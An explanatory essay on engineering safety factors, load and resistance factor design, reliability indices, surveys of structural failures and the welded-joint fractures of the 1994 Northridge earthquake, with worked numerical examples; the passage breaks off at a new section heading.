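# Safety factors, design codes and conservatism as substitutes for validation

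## What safety factors and design codes do when a design cannot be fully tested

A safety factor is the load that engineers calculate a design can withstand, divided by the load they expect it to meet. A factor of 2 on a bridge means that, according to the calculations, the bridge could carry twice its heaviest expected load. A design code is a published set of rules, and a design that follows them can go into use without its own test. Engineers rely on both because they often have to approve a structure or vehicle before anyone has seen it carry its worst load. They cannot produce a severe earthquake to inspect a building, and a spacecraft goes through the full sequence of launch, vacuum and re-entry only when it flies.

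Partial tests are often possible. In August 2025, a team in Guizhou province, China, simulated a traffic jam by driving 96 trucks with a total weight of 3,360 tonnes onto the Huajiang Grand Canyon Bridge (Yang, Liu and Zhang, 2025, *World's highest bridge passes stress test*). The team parked them at set points on the deck, 625 metres above the river (ENR, 2025, *Load Test for World's Highest Bridge Is Complete in Guizhou, China*). Engineers call such real-world evidence validation, whether it comes from a test or a service record. The test validated the bridge's response to heavy traffic, but it could not reproduce the strongest gale the bridge will face or decades of repeated loading. The case that the bridge can withstand those rests largely on calculation.

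Emergency equipment is even harder to validate. *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) points out that everyone involved hopes the emergency never comes. Real catastrophes are therefore not an acceptable source of test data, and designers have to make their decisions before one occurs.

### A rod and its safety factor

If a steel rod has a cross-section of 100 square millimetres and its steel breaks at 400 newtons per square millimetre, the rod should break under a hanging load of 40 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of four tonnes. If the heaviest expected load is 20 kilonewtons, the safety factor against breaking is 40 divided by 20, or 2.

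Margin is a broader term for any reserve between expected demand and calculated capacity. The rod's margin can be expressed as a factor of 2 or a difference of 20 kilonewtons. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose *Safe Design* (2006) surveys how engineers design for safety, gives the minimum distance between aircraft in flight as an example of an additive margin. Toxicologists use ratios between doses. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* traces the best-known ratio to 1954, when Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing a dose that did animals no harm by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake for people. Toxicologists now usually explain the 100 as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and humans, multiplied by another 10 for differences among humans.

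The rod's factor of 2 applies to one failure mode, or way of failing, which is snapping under a pull. Ordinary steel starts to stretch permanently, or yield, well before it snaps. If this steel yields at 250 newtons per square millimetre, the rod yields at 25 kilonewtons and its factor against yielding is only 1.25.

Suppose the 20 kilonewtons push on the same rod, which is one metre long, instead of pulling on it. A slender rod under compression can bow sideways and collapse, which engineers call buckling. For a rod with hinged ends, the buckling load is π²EI/L², where L is the length, E is the stiffness of the steel (about 200,000 newtons per square millimetre) and I measures how well the cross-section resists bending (about 796 mm⁴ for a round rod of this size). This rod's buckling load is about 1.6 kilonewtons, so the same steel rod that had a factor of 2 against snapping has a factor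 of only 0.08 against buckling. This is why, as Hansson notes, engineers may require one factor against permanent deformation and another against fatigue, the slow cracking that repeated loads cause.

Conservatism means choosing assumptions, values or designs that favour safety at the expense of performance. For example, a designer might calculate with the strength of the weakest test bar instead of the average, or order a thicker rod than the calculation requires. Such choices add weight, material and cost. Hansson's *Safety Factors* describes a similar trade-off in trees. A thick stem survives storms that a thin one would not, but the tree may lose the competition for light to a taller, more slender neighbour.

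### Testing, calculating, or following a code

An authority can accept a design because it passed a test, because a calculation shows a sufficient margin, or because it follows rules based on earlier designs that worked. Most approvals combine these methods, but each method has different weaknesses.

A test gives the most direct evidence, but only about the conditions the testers thought to apply. Before the Passerelle Solferino, a footbridge in Paris, opened in 1999, 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to expose any tendency to vibrate. It still swayed on opening day and closed that day. The engineer Henry Petroski explained in American Scientist (2004) that walkers push slightly sideways at half the frequency of their footfalls, and that footbridge designers had not counted this force as a load. Once the deck began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which increased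 the movement.

When a design cannot be fully tested, engineers can rely on a theory to calculate whether it will hold, and add a margin in case the theory is wrong. Builders have added spare strength since antiquity, but explicit numerical safety factors are fairly recent. Hansson reports that the Oxford English Dictionary's earliest use of the term comes from an 1858 manual by W. J. M. Rankine, and that in the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension. The recommended factor can be far higher where a failure could kill. *Positivism in Newtonian Mechanics* (2024) cites a standard machine-design textbook by Budynas and Nisbett that goes up to 12.

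A designer who follows a code has less to work out alone, because other people's tests and accidents have already shaped its rules. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, describes this process as "fly-fix-fly" in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003), which compares industries. After a failure, investigators reconstruct the cause, designers change the part, and the change eventually enters the standards. A code therefore records past validation, which applies to a new design only as far as that design resembles the ones that supplied the evidence.

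Leveson argues that fly-fix-fly works well for airliners because their designs change slowly. When manufacturers introduced electronic flight controls and screen-based cockpits, accident rates on those aircraft rose and pilots began to make different kinds of error. Fly-fix-fly worked badly for the first American intercontinental missiles, which were new in almost every respect. Within 18 months of the Atlas F entering service, four of the 71 missiles had blown up in their silos during tests. In one silo, the designers had sized the lift's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile and had not considered that the crew would have to lower it again if they did not fire it.

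It is also hard to judge how closely a new design resembles the old ones, because rules can stay in use after the reasons for them are forgotten. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, compare the evolution of some safety factors to a blindfolded walker looking for the highest point in a hilly landscape. The walker feels the slope, takes a step and forgets the path so far. The final position may be good, but nobody can reconstruct why. An engineer who inherits such a rule may not know which feature of the old designs made it work.

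The Dee Bridge, a railway bridge of cast-iron beams with wrought-iron ties, shows the risk of relying on precedent. The British government's inspector disliked this type of bridge but passed the Dee in 1846. By one historian's account, he virtually admitted that he did so because so many apparently successful ones already stood. But the Dee was the longest of its type, at nearly 100 feet. It collapsed in 1847, just after workers had added a load of gravel to the roadbed.

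### What the reserve is meant to cover

Standard accounts of structural mechanics, as Hansson summarises them, give a safety factor five things to compensate for:

- higher loads than the designer foresaw
- worse material than the designer foresaw
- an imperfect theory of the failure mechanism
- failure mechanisms that may be unknown
- human error, for example in the design

The rod shows how one safety factor can serve several of these purposes. Suppose the load is 30% higher than expected, at 26 kilonewtons. The steel is 15% weaker than specified, which lowers the breaking load to 34 kilonewtons, and the theory overstates strength by a further 10%, which lowers it to 30.6. The rod still holds, because its breaking load is about 1.18 times the actual load. The reserve covers a shortfall from any source, but only up to a limit. If a draughtsman halves the diameter by mistake, the area falls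 to a quarter, and even a rod designed with a factor of 2 breaks at 10 kilonewtons, half its intended load.

In *Safety Factors*, Hansson separates variability from genuine uncertainty. Loads and materials vary. For example, some trucks are heavier than others and some steel bars are weaker, and engineers can in principle measure these differences. Imperfect theory, unknown mechanisms and human error are sources of uncertainty because they involve what engineers do not know or have got wrong. A wrong theory also causes a systematic error in every part designed with it, so making more parts does not average the error out.

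Even variability is hard to quantify exactly for the rare, extreme values on which safety depends. Suppose steel bars have an average strength of 100 units with a standard deviation of 10. A normal curve and a lognormal curve, two common shapes for such data, put 15.9% and 15.7% of the bars below 90, and a few dozen tests could not show which curve is right. But the chance of a bar falling below 60 is about 1 in 32,000 under the normal curve and about 1 in 5 million under the lognormal. Hansson cites this problem, which specialists call distribution arbitrariness, as a major reason why engineers use safety factors even for hazards they would rather treat as probabilities.

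### Factors or probabilities

Some engineers have wanted to drop the safety factor. In *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1961), Alfred Freudenthal pointed out that load and strength both vary, so their ratio varies too, and no single value of it has much meaning. He recommended replacing the factor with the probability of failure, which he called the "only rational quantitative measure" of safety. His criticism of the factor is sound. Two rods can both have a factor of 2, but if one is made from a steel with less consistent strength, it will break more often. A reliability calculation can distinguish them because it estimates the chance that load exceeds strength.

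Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that probabilistic design and safety factors serve different purposes. Probabilities help to set priorities and compare safety measures. In most applications, though, too much is uncertain for the analysis to yield an objective probability of failure, and safety factors remain indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. This view rests on a point from Hansson's earlier paper, that it is hard to see how a calculation could be adjusted for the possibility that it is wrong.

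Hansson gives the example of a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysis gives such a low chance of sinking that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should insist on the lifeboats anyway, since the analysis may be mistaken. That seems right, but the example supports lifeboats better than it supports safety factors, because lifeboats are useful in many kinds of sinking, while a thicker hull helps only if the hull's strength was the problem.

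Specialists in structural probability concede much of this. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), which publishes a model code for probabilistic design, treats its failure probabilities as degrees of belief. Its *Bayesian Interpretation of Probabilities* adds that the numbers leave out gross errors, which is one of the main reasons calculated probabilities differ from actual failure rates. *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues, 2025) notes that the field often calls these probabilities "nominal", because they depend on a model and on the available observations. But JCSS also rejects going back to fixed factors when data are lacking, because judgement is inevitable and a probabilistic method at least makes it explicit.

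Doorn and Hansson make the stronger case on whether to keep a reserve, but their argument does not settle how large it should be. If a danger cannot be given a meaningful probability, no calculation can show whether a safety factor of 1.5 or 3 is enough. In practice the number comes from experience with earlier designs, so Clausen and Cantwell call any verdict of "sufficiently safe" provisional. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering*, however, reports that high factors in codes, together with little information on how structures actually behave, have led some engineers to believe that absolute safety is attainable.

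### Failure modes that nobody listed

Unknown mechanisms fit poorly on the list of five. A factor is a ratio for a particular failure mode, as the rod showed, but in the standard account it is also meant to help against modes that no one has identified. Fauriat (2026) argues in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* that it cannot, because a multiplier of 1.5 assumes that the analyst has listed the failure modes that matter and that anything missing is similar in size to what is listed. Fauriat, who says a language model generated the paper's prose, argues this without a count of failures. Budynas and Nisbett's textbook similarly includes "uncertainty as to the length of any list of uncertainties" among the designer's uncertainties.

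The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, is the classic example supporting Fauriat. It collapsed in 1940 in a wind of 42 miles per hour, and investigators found that its design had followed then accepted practice. *The 30-year failure cycle*, by Brady, groups it with other bridge collapses that P. G. Sibly and A. C. Walker studied in 1977. Sibly and Walker concluded that the designers had provided the strength that accepted practice required, and that the cause was "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". An effect that hardly mattered in small or heavy bridges became decisive as bridges of the same type grew longer and lighter. At Tacoma, that effect was the movement of a flexible deck in wind, which a larger safety factor on cable strength would not have addressed.

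John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge in the nineteenth century, added stiffening trusses and diagonal stays to protect his bridges from wind. His successors saw no wind failures, judged the stays redundant and left them out.

Yet the George Washington Bridge in New York, completed in 1931, went much further beyond precedent and succeeded. Its 3,500-foot main span was 95% longer than the previous record (ASK Magazine, 2013). Novelty alone, then, does not predict failure. *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) suggests that new types often do well because their designers take little for granted, and that the danger grows once success has made the type familiar. The George Washington's deck weighed 31,000 pounds per foot, against less than 6,000 at Tacoma. That weight probably helped steady it in the wind, whether or not its designers intended it to.

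A safety margin can protect against an unforeseen failure if it happens to add the property needed to resist it. For example, extra weight or stiffness can help a structure resist wind, and spare strength can compensate for a hidden flaw in the steel. The designer cannot know in advance whether the margin will help. How often, in practice, does a margin chosen for known failure modes protect against one that nobody has thought of?

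## Building codes: accepting a structure that has never been loaded

There are millions of buildings, and almost nobody loads one to its design limit before people move in. In *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a short history from NIST, the US standards institute, the structural engineer Bruce Ellingwood explains that civil structures are large and usually one of a kind, so their designers rely on calculation far more than engineers in other fields do. The building code sets the loads designers must assume and the reserve of strength they must keep.

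### From one factor to several

For much of the twentieth century, that reserve was a single factor on stress. An engineer calculated the stress in each part under everyday loads and checked that it stayed below a fixed fraction of the material's strength. *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, a 1980 study by the US National Bureau of Standards, gives American limits of 0.66 of yield strength for steel beams of standard shape and 0.2 to 0.25 of the strength of small, flawless test pieces for timber. Committees chose these numbers by judgement. A limit of 60% of yield implies a factor of 5/3, but according to NIST nobody knew how likely such a structure was to fail.

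Safety factors fell as experience grew. Moynihan and Allwood (2014), in *Utilization of structural steel in buildings*, cite a history of British steel design in which the factor drops from 4 in the 1880s to between 1.3 and 1.45 in the European code that took over in 2010. Steel had become more consistent and theory had improved, but Britain also cut its factors during the Second World War to save scarce materials, not because knowledge had improved.

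A single safety factor protects some structures much better than others. Suppose a heavy concrete roof weighs 80 units and a light one weighs 20, and engineers design both for 20 units of snow with a factor of 1.5. The heavy roof can carry 150 units including its own weight, so it can hold 70 units of snow, 3.5 times the expected amount. The light roof can carry 60, so it can hold 40 units of snow, only twice the expected amount. Engineers know a roof's own weight quite accurately, so most of the heavy roof's reserve covers a load that hardly varies.

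A single safety factor can be dangerous when two loads oppose each other. The National Bureau of Standards gives the example of a tall structure whose weight compresses its base at 400 pounds per square inch (psi), while the wind pulls on one side of the base at 500 psi. The net pull is 100 psi, so if the material can resist 200 psi, the structure appears to have a safety factor of 2. But a wind load only 20% higher pulls at 600 psi, which raises the net pull to 200 psi, the most the material can resist. Engineers have blamed this effect for the collapse of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England in 1965.

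The remedy is to give each source of uncertainty its own factor. Load and resistance factor design requires that

φR ≥ γ₁Q₁ + γ₂Q₂ + …

where R is the calculated strength of a part and each Q is the effect of one kind of load. The resistance factor φ is normally below 1 and allows for weak material or an inexact formula. The load factors γ are usually above 1, and they are larger for loads that are harder to predict. For a floor, the 1980 study recommended 1.2 times the structure's own weight plus 1.6 times the load from people and furniture, and American engineers still use those two numbers. Where weight helps to hold a structure down, the study recommended counting only 0.9 of the weight against 1.3 times the wind. In the tower example that gives a net pull of 650 minus 360, or 290 psi, and the design fails the check.

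Engineers apply this check to each limit state, a condition the structure must avoid. Collapse, buckling and overturning are ultimate limit states, while excessive sagging or cracking is a serviceability limit state. The unity check is the factored load divided by the factored strength, and it must not exceed 1.0. Concrete designers used separate load and strength factors before 1980, but they chose the values largely by judgement.

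### The reliability index

To choose the factors more systematically, engineers use the reliability index, β, a measure of safety that they can compare across steel, concrete and timber.

Let R be the capacity of a part and Q the demand on it. Both are uncertain, and the part fails if R − Q is less than zero. If R and Q are independent and each follows a normal curve, their difference follows a normal curve too. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The reliability index is the number of standard deviations between that mean and zero:

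β = (mean of R − mean of Q) / √(σ_R² + σ_Q²)

Here σ_R and σ_Q are the standard deviations of capacity and demand. The probability of failure is the share of a normal curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean.

Take a demand with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and a capacity whose standard deviation is 10% of its mean. If the mean capacity is 1.5, its standard deviation is 0.15. The standard deviation of the difference is √(0.15² + 0.2²), or 0.25, so the index is 0.5 divided by 0.25, which is 2. The same calculation for larger factors gives:

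| Mean capacity divided by mean demand | Reliability index | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 0.00000001 |

The index quantifies Freudenthal's complaint about safety factors. If capacity varied by 20% instead of 10%, a safety factor of 2 would give an index of 2.2, and the failure probability would be about 60 times as high, at 0.013.

The bottom row of the table is much less trustworthy than the top one because it depends more on the assumed curve. The National Bureau of Standards' approximate formula for lognormal curves gives probabilities of about 0.035, 0.001 and 0.0000005 for the same three factors. Switching to lognormal curves therefore raises the table's first probability by half and its last about thirtyfold.

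### Calibrating new factors to old buildings

In the summer of 1979, Ellingwood and three other specialists met at the Bureau to choose load factors that would work for every common building material. They took their target for the index from existing practice. Using statistics on real loads and strengths, they calculated the index for beams, columns, walls and welds that just met the specifications of the day. The average was about 3.0 for parts carrying weight, people or snow. It was 2.5 where wind was involved and 1.75 for earthquakes. They then chose load factors that would give new designs about the same values.

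On a normal curve, these indices correspond to failure probabilities of roughly 0.001, 0.006 and 0.04. Hardly anyone starting from scratch would accept a failure probability 30 times as high for earthquakes as for ordinary weight. The team saw the problem and said the profession could show that its simplified wind and earthquake calculations were conservative, show that the safety level for weight and snow was needlessly high, justify the difference, or raise the wind and earthquake loads. They saw arguments for and against each option and left the choice to a wider debate. The national load standard adopted their criteria in 1982, and NIST describes the criteria as essentially unchanged in every edition up to 1998.

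The European code sets a target reliability index of 3.8 over a 50-year working life, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.00007. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, points out that this target does not depend on the cost of extra safety, although in theory it should. The code also does not specify whether the target is based on economics or on protecting life.

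Calibration relies on the inference that, because the old buildings mostly stood up, a new building with the same calculated index should be about as safe. This works if the new building resembles the old ones in everything the calculation leaves out. For example, brick partitions and solid cladding can stiffen a frame in an earthquake even though its designer never counted them. This may partly explain why buildings with a calculated index of 1.75 did better than predicted. An open-plan building with glass walls can reach the same index without that added stiffness. The inference can also fail for a familiar kind of building, as it did when code-approved steel joints cracked in the 1994 Northridge earthquake.

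The National Bureau of Standards limited its results to buildings and similar structures, excluding traffic loads on bridges and sudden loads inside reactor containments. Within those limits, calibrating to old practice was probably the best choice available, since a target derived from theory alone would have depended on the far tails of the probability distributions.

### Margins inside the formulas

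Codes also contain safety margins that do not appear as factors. When an American engineer specifies concrete of a certain strength, the acceptance rules are meant to keep the chance of getting weaker concrete below 10%. If the strength varies by 15%, the average strength must be about 24% higher than the value used in the calculation.

Zdeněk Bažant and Qiang Yu described another such reserve in *Reliability, Brittleness, Covert Understrength Factors, and Fringe Formulas in Concrete Design Codes* (2006). No exact theory predicts when a concrete beam will fail in shear, which usually happens along a diagonal crack, so code writers fit a formula to laboratory tests. The results scatter widely, and the code writers drew the formula near their lower edge rather than through the middle. Most beams are therefore stronger than the formula predicts, even before anyone applies a safety factor. Bažant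 and Yu objected that engineers cannot work out how reliable a beam is if part of its margin is hidden. They wanted codes to give the average strength and the scatter separately.

This kind of hidden margin holds only for beams like those tested in the laboratory, most of which were small because large test beams are expensive. Deep concrete beams without shear reinforcement fail at a lower average stress than shallow ones, so a formula that predicts strengths safely below the test results for small beams may predict a strength much closer to the real one for a very deep beam. The designer of the deep beam applies the same visible factors, which don't show that the hidden margin may be smaller.

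Steel design has similar reserves. Moynihan and Allwood cite a comparison in which most strengths measured in tests were almost double those predicted by the European code. Code writers who see such a gap may be tempted to save material by making the formula more accurate. If they do so without raising an explicit safety factor, they remove a reserve that existed in the buildings whose record they rely on.

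### A failure mode that strength does not affect

The reliability index covers only the failure modes that somebody has put into an equation. Suppose the structure in the worked example can also fail in another way, with a probability of 0.001, and extra strength makes no difference to it. If the two modes are independent, the total probability of failure is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − 0.001)

where p is the figure from the table. With a factor of 1.5 the total is about 0.024, and with a factor of 2 it is 0.0012. With a factor of 3 it is 0.00100001. Raising the factor from 2 to 3 makes the calculated strength failure about 14,000 times less likely but cuts the total by only 17%. No factor, however large, brings the total below 0.001. An engineer who looked only at the strength calculation for the strongest version would underestimate the danger about 70,000 times.

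The Tacoma Narrows Bridge failed in a mode of this kind. As its deck twisted, the movement changed the wind's force on it, which fed more energy into the twisting. Engineers call this flutter. The wind speed at which it starts depends mainly on the deck's shape, weight, stiffness and damping, and hardly at all on the steel's strength. Forty years after the collapse, the National Bureau of Standards named wind flutter among the ultimate limit states that designers should consider.

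The flat floor of 0.001 is a simplification, because thicker parts that add strength can also help prevent other kinds of failure. The practical value of a larger factor depends on how many real failures it would have prevented.

### What causes real buildings to fail

*Design of Safe Timber Structures* (Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues, 2007) reviews several surveys of structural failures. In one of the largest, Matousek and Schneider examined 800 cases of damage and recorded, for 723 of them, how the people involved had treated the influence that started the damage. Nobody had considered it in 26% of these cases, and people had considered it incorrectly in another 26% and insufficiently in 16%. In 22% they had considered it and accepted the risk, and the remaining 10% were unclear. So in about two-thirds of these cases, people had missed or mishandled an influence that a margin was supposed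 to cover.

Another researcher, Walker, concluded that larger safety factors would not have helped in 90% of the failures, which he put down mainly to gross human error. In the largest group, at 36%, people had misjudged the loads or how the structure would behave. Faulty erection accounted for 13%, and serious mistakes in calculations or drawings for 7%. Larger factors could have helped with the other 10%, which included failures from poor materials or inaccurate assumptions about supports. Walker attributed none of the failures to an unlucky variation or combination of loads.

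Two roof collapses in early 2003 illustrate these errors. In the Danish town of Ballerup, two main timber trusses of a new cycling arena fell when there was no snow on the roof. Investigators found several mistakes in the structural analysis. At an exhibition hall in Jyväskylä, Finland, four trusses collapsed two weeks after the hall opened, when the snow load was a quarter of the design value. The failure began at a joint in which builders had fitted only 7 of the 33 steel dowels. If the joint's strength was proportional to the number of dowels, it would have needed a safety factor of almost 5 just to make up for the missing ones.

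Walker's figure of zero for unlucky loads more likely shows that existing safety factors work than that they do little, since a survey of failures leaves out the ones they prevent. That figure would rise if codes cut their factors sharply. His numbers show how little an extra margin would add to what buildings already have.

The surveys also leave out buildings that contained a serious error and stood anyway because they had strength to spare, so the surveys cannot show how often a margin protects a structure from a danger its designer missed. Frühwald and colleagues add that the data are biased even as a record of failures, because reporting is voluntary and the people involved often want to hide what happened.

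Still, separate surveys agree on the main point. Frühwald's later study, *Analysis of structural failures in timber structures*, attributed 41.5% of 127 failures to weak or missing strength design, and only about 11% to wood quality and production methods combined.

Engineers often call calculated failure probabilities "notional" because they leave out such gross errors. If Walker's split held everywhere, the total failure rate for buildings would be about ten times the rate from causes that safety factors can cover, though biases in the data make this only a rough guide. Vrouwenvelder reports that methods for estimating human error are still far from being usefully combined with structural reliability calculations.

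Vrouwenvelder also distinguishes between dangers that designers foresee, dangers that they know about but overlook, and dangers that nobody knows about. He thinks completely unknown dangers are very rare, and that forgotten or underestimated ones matter more. The surveys support him, since most of the causes they list were familiar to engineers at the time. A second engineer with ordinary knowledge therefore has a fair chance of catching the mistake in a conventional building. Hauser (1979), in *Lessons From European Failures*, similarly found from about 800 cases that very few of the errors were unavoidable, and that a little extra checking would have helped considerably in most of them.

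Checking will not catch everything, so codes also require robustness, meaning that damage to one part should not bring down the rest. An engineer can provide it by tying floors and columns together so that the load has another path if one column fails. The engineer does not need to know whether a gas explosion, a lorry or a design mistake will remove the column, so robustness is better suited to dangers the code does not list than a higher safety factor on each part, though it helps only if the initial damage is local.

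### What the margin costs

A beam with a unity check of 1.0 has exactly the reserve the code requires, and one with 0.5 uses half the capacity the code allows. Moynihan and Allwood collected these values, which they call utilisation ratios, for 10,130 steel beams in 23 British building designs. The average was 0.40, or 0.54 when weighted by mass, which suggests that almost half of the steel in the beams was not needed to meet the code.

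This surplus comes on top of the code's own factors. If a floor's permanent and variable loads are equal, the European factors of 1.35 and 1.5 require a strength of about 1.43 times the assumed load. A beam with a utilisation of 0.54 therefore has about 2.6 times the strength it needs for that load.

Moynihan and Allwood attribute most of the surplus to rationalisation, the practice of using a few beam sizes throughout a building to save labour. Between 1960 and 1990, fabrication labour in Britain went from costing about as much as the steel to almost three times as much, so it often became cheaper to waste steel than to detail every beam separately. In a typical building in their sample, the five most common sizes made up about three-quarters of the beams.

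A later study of 30 buildings, *Regularity and optimisation practice in steel structural frames in real design cases* (Dunant et al., 2018), supports a different explanation. It found that 36% of the steel was unused. Most of this surplus came from designers' apparent reluctance to go above a utilisation of 0.8, which added their own safety factor to the one in the code. This explanation seems stronger than regularity, because the study checked whether more regular buildings wasted more steel and found that they did not. Both explanations may be true of different beams, since a designer can stop at 0.8 for the beam with the highest utilisation and then use the same size for its neighbours.

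The averages probably overstate the waste a little. Moynihan and Allwood excluded beams with a utilisation above 1.0, assuming designers later replaced them with larger ones, and the replacements might have raised the average. Their ratios also left out floor vibration, which determined beam sizes in large parts of three buildings. But those buildings had above-average utilisation by mass, so vibration does not explain the low figures.

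Designers also tend to assume heavy loads. *Reserve capacity and vertical extension potential in steel framed buildings* (Gillott, Davison and Densley Tingley, 2025) cites a study of 95 buildings whose designers had allowed for an average of 4.63 kilonewtons of people and furniture per square metre. Measurements in 13 earlier studies averaged 0.63. Part of that gap is justified, because a floor has to survive its most crowded hour, when the load can be well above average. But the European code recommends only 2.5 to 4.2 for offices, so many designers had exceeded a figure that already allowed for crowding.

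Gillott and colleagues also designed 11,252 imaginary steel-framed offices by computer to see where the spare capacity in columns comes from. Designs that followed the European code as efficiently as possible had an average reserve of 10%. Conservative or defensive use of the same code raised it to more than 30%. Owners can use some of this reserve to add storeys without strengthening the frame. This was possible in 9% to 89% of the buildings, depending on how engineers designed and reassessed them.

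Excess material in buildings does considerable environmental harm. Steelmaking produces about 9% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from energy and industry, and more than a quarter of all steel goes into buildings. The University of Cambridge reports that designers could remove up to 40% of the material in some building frames and still satisfy the code.

Moynihan and Allwood say that removing the surplus would lose no safety, since the surplus does not enhance it. That is right about the code's requirements but too strong for real buildings. If a floor has one beam at a utilisation of 0.95 and ten at 0.3, the surplus in the ten adds little safety against a general overload, because the first beam will fail early unless its neighbours can take over its load. But if the designer has made a mistake about one of the ten, the surplus may save it, since a beam at 0.3 can lose two-thirds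 of its strength and still pass the check.

This also affects what we can conclude from the safety record of buildings. The 1980 calibration used members that just met the specifications, while the British studies found that real members often exceed requirements by a wide margin. If American buildings of the 1970s were similar, part of their good record came from material that the code didn't require. A designer who trims every beam to a utilization ratio of exactly 1.0 would still comply with the code but lose that protection. Dunant and colleagues found that designs made with software already used their steel much more fully.

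### Designs outside the rules

The National Bureau of Standards describes limit state design as three tasks: identifying the ways a structure could fail, deciding how safe it must be against each, and checking the design. For a normal building, the code committee has already done the first two, but the designer of an unusual structure may have to do all three.

Current codes allow designs that depart from their ordinary rules, but the designer must justify them. The International Building Code, which most American states and cities use as their model, lets the local building official approve an alternative material or method if it is at least equivalent to what the code prescribes in strength, durability, fire resistance and safety. The official can require tests if the evidence is too weak. The American load standard accepts designs justified by analysis, testing or both if they are at least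 as reliable as similar structures designed by the ordinary rules, and it requires independent peer review. The European code permits alternative rules on similar terms and has an annex on design assisted by testing.

An engineer can support such a case with a full reliability calculation instead of the standard factors. Vrouwenvelder would like software to make this easy whenever a design fails its unity check, so that the engineer could find out whether the structure is unsafe or the code is just cautious. Engineers can get more direct evidence from a proof load, a heavy test load placed on the finished structure, though he advises them to consider carefully which uncertainties remain afterwards.

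The standard of equivalence works well for a new steel alloy in an ordinary frame, because engineers know what to compare it with. It is much harder to apply to a new structural form. The designer can calculate a reliability index of 3.0 for each failure mode on the usual list, but that list comes from older structures, and the peer reviewers have to judge whether the new form could fail in ways the list omits.

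## The 1994 Northridge earthquake: welded joints the code had approved

Engineers who designed steel-framed buildings in California in the 1980s rarely had to justify the joints between beams and columns, because almost all of them used the same design. The beams were I-shaped, with a flat flange at the top and bottom and an upright web between them. On site, workers bolted the web to a small plate on the column and welded both flanges directly to the column. Designers assumed that the bolts carried the floor's weight and the flange welds resisted bending. The 1988 Uniform Building Code, the model code for the western United States, treated this joint as "prequalified", so designers could use it with very little calculation.

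On 17 January 1994 an earthquake struck Northridge, a district of Los Angeles, and many of these joints cracked.

### A frame designed to bend

Engineers call this type of structure a moment frame. It has no diagonal braces or solid walls, so its rigid joints have to keep it from folding sideways. Designers expected that in a severe earthquake the ends of the beams would yield, bending back and forth and absorbing energy while the columns stayed upright. The building might need repairs, but they expected it to stay standing.

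A frame that can bend this way needs much less strength than one that has to stay undamaged, so codes let designers divide the estimated earthquake force by a large number. In *Performance of Large Seismic Steel Moment Connections Under Cyclic Loads*, Popov and Tsai give a divisor of 8 in one set of American provisions and 12 in another, which used lower permitted stresses. A divisor of 8 amounts to a safety factor of one-eighth relative to the force on a frame that never yields.

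Ductility, the ability to deform a long way without breaking, protected the building. Engineers measured it as plastic rotation, the angle through which a joint bends permanently. They believed the standard joint could reach 0.015 to 0.02 radians, or about one degree, without losing much strength.

### The tests behind the joint

*Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings in Earthquakes*, a 2000 history from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), traces this belief to laboratory tests, many of them done at the University of California, Berkeley, under Egor Popov. In 1969 Popov and Pinkney reported on 24 joints with beams only 8 inches deep. The joints reached plastic rotations of 0.046 to 0.069 radians, well above what engineers later looked for. They urged caution in extrapolating the results to other beam sizes, but the American steel specification still cited their tests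 in support of welded flanges in 1989.

*Cyclic loading of full-size steel connections* (Popov and Stephen, 1972) describes the next series of tests, which used beams 18 and 24 inches deep. All the joints reached a rotation of at least 0.02 radians, but four of the five with bolted webs then broke abruptly.

The designers of a 47-storey tower in San Francisco wanted to use beams and columns 36 inches deep. Joints of that size were too strong for the available test equipment, so Popov, Amin and colleagues (1985), in *Cyclic Behavior of Large Beam-column Assemblies*, built eight at half size. The first six failed abruptly, mostly in or beside the welds, and their beams had hardly yielded. Most of the permanent rotation came from the panel zone, the part of the column between the beam flanges. The team counted four of the eight joints as satisfactory. One of those four had failed early when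 the weld on a stiffening plate broke, but the team included it because they assumed builders could make that weld properly.

Popov and colleagues concluded that they had verified the tower's design criteria. That conclusion had some basis, because their main question was whether the joints needed extra stiffening plates, and the tests showed that they did. But the tests gave little evidence that the beams would bend before the welds broke.

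Popov and Tsai then tested 18 joints of several types. All reached the strength designers would have calculated from the steel's specified yield stress, so they would all have passed a test of strength alone, but their ductility was erratic. Of the eight that resembled normal practice, according to FEMA, only four exceeded a plastic rotation of 0.01 radians.

The clearest warning came from Engelhardt and Husain (1993), whose paper *Cyclic-Loading Performance of Welded Flange-Bolted Web Connections* appeared a month before the earthquake. They tested eight large joints, and only one reached their target rotation of 0.015 radians. All eight fractured at or near a flange weld. They had earlier suggested that faulty welding and inspection might be to blame, but a prominent welding expert replied that their specimens should not be treated as typical of the industry.

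Most researchers had blamed such fractures on poor workmanship that careful inspection would prevent. FEMA's history concludes that the poor workmanship was systemic. Popov later told Engineering News-Record, "My flaw was that I wasn't sufficiently loudmouthed about how bad they were."

Even if every specimen had passed, so few tests would have proved little about the hundreds of joints in a large building. If eight joints out of eight pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level.

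### How the beams outgrew the tests

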